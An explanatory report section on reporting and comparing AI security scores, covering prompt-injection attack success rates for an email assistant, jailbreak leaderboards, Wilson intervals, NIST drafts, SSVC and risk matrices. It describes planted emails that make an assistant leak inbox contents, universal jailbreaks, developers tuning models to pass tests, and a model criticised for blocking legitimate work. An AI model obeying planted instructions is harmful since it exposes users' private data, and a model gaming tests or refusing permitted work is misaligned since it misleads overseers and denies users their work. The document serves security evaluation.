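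### When a comparison holds

A difference between two scores is a good reason to prefer one system if both tests had the same intended use, threat model, effort and judge. For the payment agent, both models must read the same invoices with the tools, filters and spending limits the company will use. The attackers need the same access, aims, skill, budget and chance to adapt to each model. The judge must be about equally accurate on both models. The difference must also be larger than chance would explain.

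Few published comparisons meet all of these conditions, but some come close. VentureBeat reports attack success rates on Gray Swan's tool-use benchmark of 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.5, 12.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 21.9% for GPT-5.1. These figures support a claim about how well those models resisted those attacks in late 2025. A company whose agent has different tools would have to repeat the test with its own tools, and should first check whether the attacks were developed on one of the three models.

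A mismatch in test settings doesn't undermine a ranking if it favors the lower-ranked system. In FAR.AI's first round of screening, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked above two other models, although they ran at a medium reasoning level and the others ran at a high one. Lower levels generally make a model easier to jailbreak, so equal settings would hardly have changed the order.

A buyer also does not need weights if one system is at least as good on every relevant measure and better on at least one. A system C with 2 leaks and 3 disruptions would be better than both A and B for the clinic and the dispatcher. But the list of measures has to be complete. If C gets its low numbers by rejecting a third of genuine requests, neither buyer may want it.

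### Whether imperfect rankings are worth publishing

FAR.AI argues that a public ranking shows which developers are behind and puts pressure on them, whereas developers' usual comparisons with their own previous models show only progress. It adds that every weakness it found belongs to a known type with existing defenses, so a low rank points to something the developer can fix. Governments could make FAR.AI's minimum standard a condition of buying a model.

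The evidence that such pressure works is thin. FAR.AI reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that its testing and disclosures led OpenAI and Google to make fixes, but this is FAR.AI's own account of work that predates the leaderboard.

The main objection is that developers will tune their models to the test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped to pay for the 2025 competition, and sponsoring laboratories received all the attack data. They can use it to build better defenses, but they can also train a model to recognize those particular attacks, which would raise its score more than its resistance to new ones. Gray Swan keeps the items in its own benchmarks private to prevent this, but outsiders then can't check whether the requests are harmful or the verdicts correct. Buyers have some reason to want such a check, because Gray Swan also works for laboratories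 and sells security products.

Needless refusals can also raise a model's rank. A model that refused every request would top FAR.AI's leaderboard, and Fable 5, which had drawn complaints for blocking legitimate work, shares first place. Attackers can also use a published ranking to choose which model to try first, but this risk seems minor because anyone able to find a jailbreak for $58 would probably soon find the weak model anyway.

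These objections apply mostly to the top of a ranking. Tuning or a short list of attacks can make a model look stronger than it is, but neither can account for the 63 universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found in Grok 4.5 by random search. A company choosing a model for a public chatbot could reasonably use the leaderboard to rule out that version of Grok until xAI fixes it. To choose between Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the company would have to test both in its own product.

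## How a score should be presented

Most buyers can't repeat a vendor's test, so they depend on what the vendor publishes alongside the score. Suppose a vendor sends its email assistant 200 planted emails and six succeed, an attack success rate of 3.0%. The table uses invented details to show what the vendor should publish with that figure.

| What to report | Why it matters | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
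| Version and configuration | A new filter or model can change the rate | Version 4.2, injection filter on, replies sent without approval |
| Intended use | The rate may not hold for other work | Reading and answering one employee's work email |
| Threat model | Other attackers may do better or worse | A stranger who wants private messages and has practiced on his own copy of the product |
| Attempts allowed | More attempts give a higher rate | One email per attack goal |
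| Judge | A judge can miss successes or raise false alarms | A program checks whether a private message left the inbox, and a person rechecks all 6 successes and 50 of the failures |
| Result and uncertainty | A small test leaves a wide range of possible rates | 6 of 200, or 3.0% (95% interval 1.4% to 6.4%) |
| Consequence of one success | The rate doesn't include the damage | A stranger can receive any message in the inbox |
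| Date | Attacks and defenses both change | November 10, 2026 |
| What makes the score void | The product may no longer match the one in the test | A new model, a changed filter, access to files or shared inboxes, or a new kind of attack that works |

The vendor should also put the result in a sentence that anyone can understand without training, such as "In our test, 3 in 100 planted emails worked, and a single one that works can cause anything in your inbox to be sent to a stranger."

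A customer, unlike the vendor, can estimate what that leak would cost. A small law firm might estimate $50,000 per leak, mostly for legal advice and notifying clients. If it expects 20 such emails a year, its expected annual loss is $30,000, or from $14,000 to $64,000 across the interval.

The list of changes that void the score matters most for products that run on the vendor's servers, because the vendor can replace the model without the customer doing anything. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) criticized a NIST draft on AI testing for giving no guidance on how often to repeat a test or what should trigger a new one.

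### Six successes in 200

The interval in the table comes from Wilson's formula, where p is the measured rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Over many independent tests, this method gives an interval that contains the true rate about 95% of the time. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0.6% to 5.4% here. It fails when no attack succeeds, because it gives an interval from 0% to 0%.

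A system that blocks every attack in 200 trials could still have a true attack success rate of about 1.5%. At that rate, a system would withstand 200 independent attempts about 5% of the time. Wilson's formula gives a slightly higher limit of 1.9% because it allows for error in both directions. Small improvements are also hard to detect. If an update reduces successful attacks from six to two, the difference could easily be luck, even though the vendor can truthfully announce a two-thirds reduction.

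These calculations assume that the 200 emails are independent. Suppose the vendor instead wrote 20 emails and made ten versions of each by changing a few words. If one version works, the other nine are more likely to work too, so they add less information than nine new emails would. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per email. The correlation ρ is 0 if the versions succeed independently and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 200 trials give about as much information as 36 independent ones. The rate is still 3.0%, but the interval widens to between 0.6% and 14%.

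The vendor also has to decide whether the interval describes these particular emails or all emails like them. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, makes this distinction for tests of AI accuracy, calling performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on similar questions in general "generalized accuracy". Generalized accuracy needs a wider interval because another set of questions might have been easier or harder. NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy when the evidence doesn't show a difference in generalized accuracy. Attackers write their own emails, so a buyer needs the wider interval. Even that interval assumes that attackers' emails resemble the vendor's, and a clever attacker will try to make theirs different.

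An average can also hide whether a system fails repeatedly on the same items or occasionally on many. In NIST's data, a group of models scored about 83% on each of two kinds of task. On word problems about tables, they tended to get the same question right or wrong every time, while on logic problems their answers to the same question varied more. Attack success rates can hide the same difference, as in the Claude tests. A vendor can study and block a few emails that always work, but if any email has a small chance of working, the vendor has nothing so specific to fix, and the customer may have to restrict what the assistant can send.

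None of these intervals covers mistakes by the judge. Suppose the person who rechecks 50 of the 194 failures finds no mistakes. The judge could still plausibly have missed as many as nine successes among the 194, which would raise the rate to 7.5%, above the top of the published interval. Checking all 194 would take a person a few hours and would remove this doubt.

### What official guidance covers

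NIST has published two drafts relevant to reporting scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first, AI 800-2, in January 2026. It covers how to choose, run and report automated tests of language models. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft's reporting practices cover measuring uncertainty, sharing test details and data, and qualifying any claims based on the test. The draft suggests that testers consider publishing results for individual test items as well as totals.

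The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to also recommend reporting the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were. They had tested 14 leading models in more than 500 runs. In full records of how agents handled customer service tasks, they found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation, which they could not have learned from the accuracy scores alone. They also argued that 90% accuracy might be enough for an agent whose work a person checks, but not for one that acts alone. For the payment agent, a vendor should therefore report the size of the largest theft in the test as well as the share of attacks that succeeded.

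The second draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), is a set of templates for documenting AI models. It includes most of the items in the email assistant's table but makes few of them compulsory. Under its default profile for models, developers should describe the intended use and how they tested the model, but results under attack, confidence intervals and a log of later changes are optional. A developer could therefore follow the profile and still publish an attack success rate with no interval. However, a developer that documents separate tests for several tasks must state which task each result applies to.

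The templates also cover only the model, not the filters around it. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that practices for documenting whole systems are less mature, so NIST left system templates for later. This is a serious gap for security scores, which depend heavily on filters and permissions. The templates are voluntary, and NIST plans to propose them as an international standard.

Guidance from other governments has a similar gap. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. The document advises testers to state a test's purpose before running it and to check automated judges against human verdicts on a representative sample. But it excludes attack testing and how to interpret results, the two subjects that someone publishing a security score most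 needs help with.

### Five formats

The same weakness in the email assistant can appear in several formats. In the table, the success rates after 10 and 100 emails are invented.

| Format | Email assistant | Best use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | 8.2 out of 10 | Sorting a long list | Readers can't tell what produced it |
| Band | High | Setting repair deadlines | Nearly equal scores can fall in different bands |
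| Vector | AV:N/AC:L/AT:P and eight more values | Checking and adjusting a rating | Few people outside security can read it |
| Curve | 3% after 1 email, 12% after 10, 25% after 100 | Judging the danger from patient attackers | It doesn't include the damage |
| Likelihood and consequence | 3 in 100 emails, $50,000 per leak | Deciding what protection is worth buying | The customer has to estimate the loss |

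A score is much more useful if readers can also see its components. A CVSS score must come with its vector, but the components of an AIVSS score are optional. An AIVSS score of 7.1 could belong to OWASP's online assistant, which has a base score of 2.1, or to a flaw with a base score of 7.1 in an agent whose capabilities add nothing to the score. The assistant's owner should restrict the agent and the other owner should patch the flaw, but neither could tell this from the 7.1 alone. OWASP could fix this by requiring the base score, factor sum and mitigation factor to be published with every score.

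### Replacing the number with an action

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces an action instead of a score. An analyst answers a few questions about a flaw, and each answer selects a branch of a decision tree that ends in an action. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute created the method in 2019 with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which developed its own tree in 2020, according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*.

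CISA's tree ends in one of four actions. Track means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and Track* means also watching it more closely. Attend means involving supervisors and fixing the flaw sooner than usual. Act means involving the organization's leaders and fixing the flaw as soon as possible.

Suppose the same agent software runs a city's water treatment and a hotel's ornamental fountains, and someone has published a working attack that gives full control of the agent to anyone with malware on the maintenance laptop. The flaw has an AIVSS score of 9.2 in both places.

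| Question | Hotel | Water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Are attackers exploiting the flaw? | No, but a working attack is public | No, but a working attack is public |
| Can they automate the attack? | No | No |
| How much control do they gain? | Total | Total |
| How much would it harm the organization's essential work and the public? | Low | High |
| **Action now** | Track | Attend |
| **Action if attacks begin** | Track | Act |

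The hotel can wait for the next routine update even if attackers start using the flaw, but the utility can't. The difference comes entirely from the fourth question. CISA's *SSVC Calculator* includes an immediate threat to public health in its highest level of harm, and a city without water would probably qualify.

SSVC has drawbacks. Somebody has to answer the fourth question for each organization, and sometimes for each system within it. The method also doesn't rank flaws that end in the same action, so a team with 40 flaws marked Attend needs another way to choose among them. And organizations can design their own trees. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* has a lowest category called Defer for suppliers and the organizations that deploy their products. Defer means "do not act at present", though the document suggests that many will still want to fix such flaws within about 90 days. Tailoring the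 tree makes the advice more relevant, but two companies' labels may then not be comparable.

The method suits prompt injection less well than the water utility's flaw, because an instruction to fix something quickly is of little use if no complete fix exists. The owner would have to read "Act" as an order to take away the agent's permissions until it can do little damage.

There is little evidence that analysts using SSVC reach the same answers. The Software Engineering Institute presented it as a method that others could test, and listed more testing of the trees as future work. CISA reports that the method has helped it set better priorities, but CISA is judging its own tree. Having only a few possible answers probably reduces small disagreements, but those that remain can change the action. If another analyst decides that the attack on the water agent gives only partial control, the utility's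 action drops from Attend to Track*. The two analysts can at least see which question they disagree about, which they couldn't do from scores of 9.2 and 8.4 alone.

### When a colored grid reverses the order

A risk matrix also starts by keeping likelihood and consequence apart. Each has its own axis of a grid, and the color of the cell where they meet gives the priority. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Cox analyzed these grids mathematically and found that they can give the smaller of two risks a higher rating. Typical matrices could correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%.

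The simplest grid has two bands on each side. Suppose a company calls a yearly chance of 50% or more "likely" and a loss of $500,000 or more "severe". A risk with both labels is High, a risk with one is Medium, and a risk with neither is Low. The company has three agents:

| Agent | Chance of an incident this year | Loss | Matrix rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting tool | 70% | $50,000 | Medium | $35,000 |
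| Email assistant | 40% | $350,000 | Low | $140,000 |
| Payment agent | 10% | $650,000 | Medium | $65,000 |

The email assistant has the largest expected loss but the lowest rating, because it falls just below the cutoff on both scales. A company that dealt with Medium risks first would protect two agents with smaller expected losses before the email assistant. Choosing at random would work better, since it would be right half the time.

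Risk matrices make the most ranking errors when frequent harms are mild and rare harms are severe. Cox found that they can be "worse than useless" in that situation. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through his proof, points out that ranking errors are possible even when likelihood and consequence are unrelated, but are more common when the relationship is negative. AI agents may often fit this pattern, because companies tend to put stronger protection on the agents that could do the most damage, so those agents fail less often than the harmless ones.

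*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells one of Cox's examples, based on a US military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the ounce counts as negligible damage and the ten pounds as marginal or critical. The matrix therefore rates the hourly leaks Medium and the weekly one High, even though the hourly leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

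Finer bands would reduce these errors but not remove them, since two risks in the same cell can still differ greatly. The expected-loss figures in the table use the same information as the matrix, so a company that has the numbers gains nothing by converting them into colors. A company that has only rough ranges can use a matrix to start a discussion, but it should treat risks that are close as tied rather than rank them by color.

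### How people read risk ratings

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomized online experiments, with 2,699 participants in total, on how well readers understand these formats. Some participants saw risks in a matrix and others read the same information as text. The matrix wasn't always better, so a few clear sentences may do as well as a diagram.

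People understood the matrix better when its labels grew at the same rate as the values they stood for. If each band stands for ten times as much as the one below, for example, the labels would be 1, 10, 100, 1,000 rather than the 1, 2, 3, 4 that many such matrices use. This probably also applies to the 0 to 4 levels of Anthropic's jailbreak scale, which is exponential too.

Color can distort decisions even when readers understand the grid. The Winton Centre, the Cambridge research group behind those experiments, found in other studies that people favored changes that moved a risk from one color to another. Suppose $10,000 could either cut one agent's expected loss by $50,000 without changing its color or cut another's by $20,000 and move it from red to amber. This bias would lead some people to choose the smaller saving. Highly numerate people showed the bias most, which is worrying because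 they are most likely to use such charts. The centre recommends avoiding color when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

These experiments used general risk information rather than AI security scores, and the participants answered questions online without spending a company's money. A security team that uses the same scale every day may learn to read it well. But the people who approve a purchase may see such a scale only once a year, so they are more like the participants.

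A vendor who describes a risk with a word such as "unlikely" should put the number beside it. One executive may take "unlikely" to mean 3% and another 30%, and for the law firm that is the difference between $30,000 and $300,000 a year. "3 in 100 emails" is also clearer than "a 3% risk", which a reader could take as the chance of a leak this year. With 20 such emails a year and an independent 3% chance for each, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 46%.

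### Who needs one number and who needs more

The best argument for a single number is speed. If a company has to sort 5,000 flaws a year and spends ten minutes reading about each, the reading alone takes about five months of one employee's time. With a score, it can sort the list at once and read only about the flaws at the top. A single number is easier for non-experts to use. If a vendor has to publish one agreed figure, it also can't choose the most flattering of nine to advertise.

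The speed is useful only if the order is roughly right. That may be true for ordinary software flaws in similar computers, but it is much less likely for AI agents, as the hotel and water utility examples show. A company can get most of the speed by sorting by score first and then asking what each agent near the top can reach.

A buyer choosing between products or protections needs separate figures for likelihood and consequence, because a better filter reduces the likelihood and a spending limit reduces the consequence. Insurers also need both, and The Box Commons reports that some already use test results to price AI liability cover. Engineers need the vector, the curve and the results for individual attacks to tell what to repair. A company's directors probably need only the plain sentence and the expected loss, provided someone they trust has read the rest.

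A vendor can serve all of these readers from one record. Amironesei and Dunietz suggest publishing different versions of a document for different audiences, or arranging it so that readers can skip what they don't need. They note that extra versions take more work to keep current, and warn that details of a test can help attackers. The email assistant's vendor could describe the kinds of email that succeeded as attacks without publishing the emails themselves, and let auditors see the originals in private.

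Someone should choose the headline measure before the test begins, so that the vendor can't pick a flattering one afterward. For the email assistant, it could be the attack success rate after ten emails with the standard settings, since a stranger can easily send that many. The vendor would then have to lead with 12%, even though the 3% figure is equally accurate.
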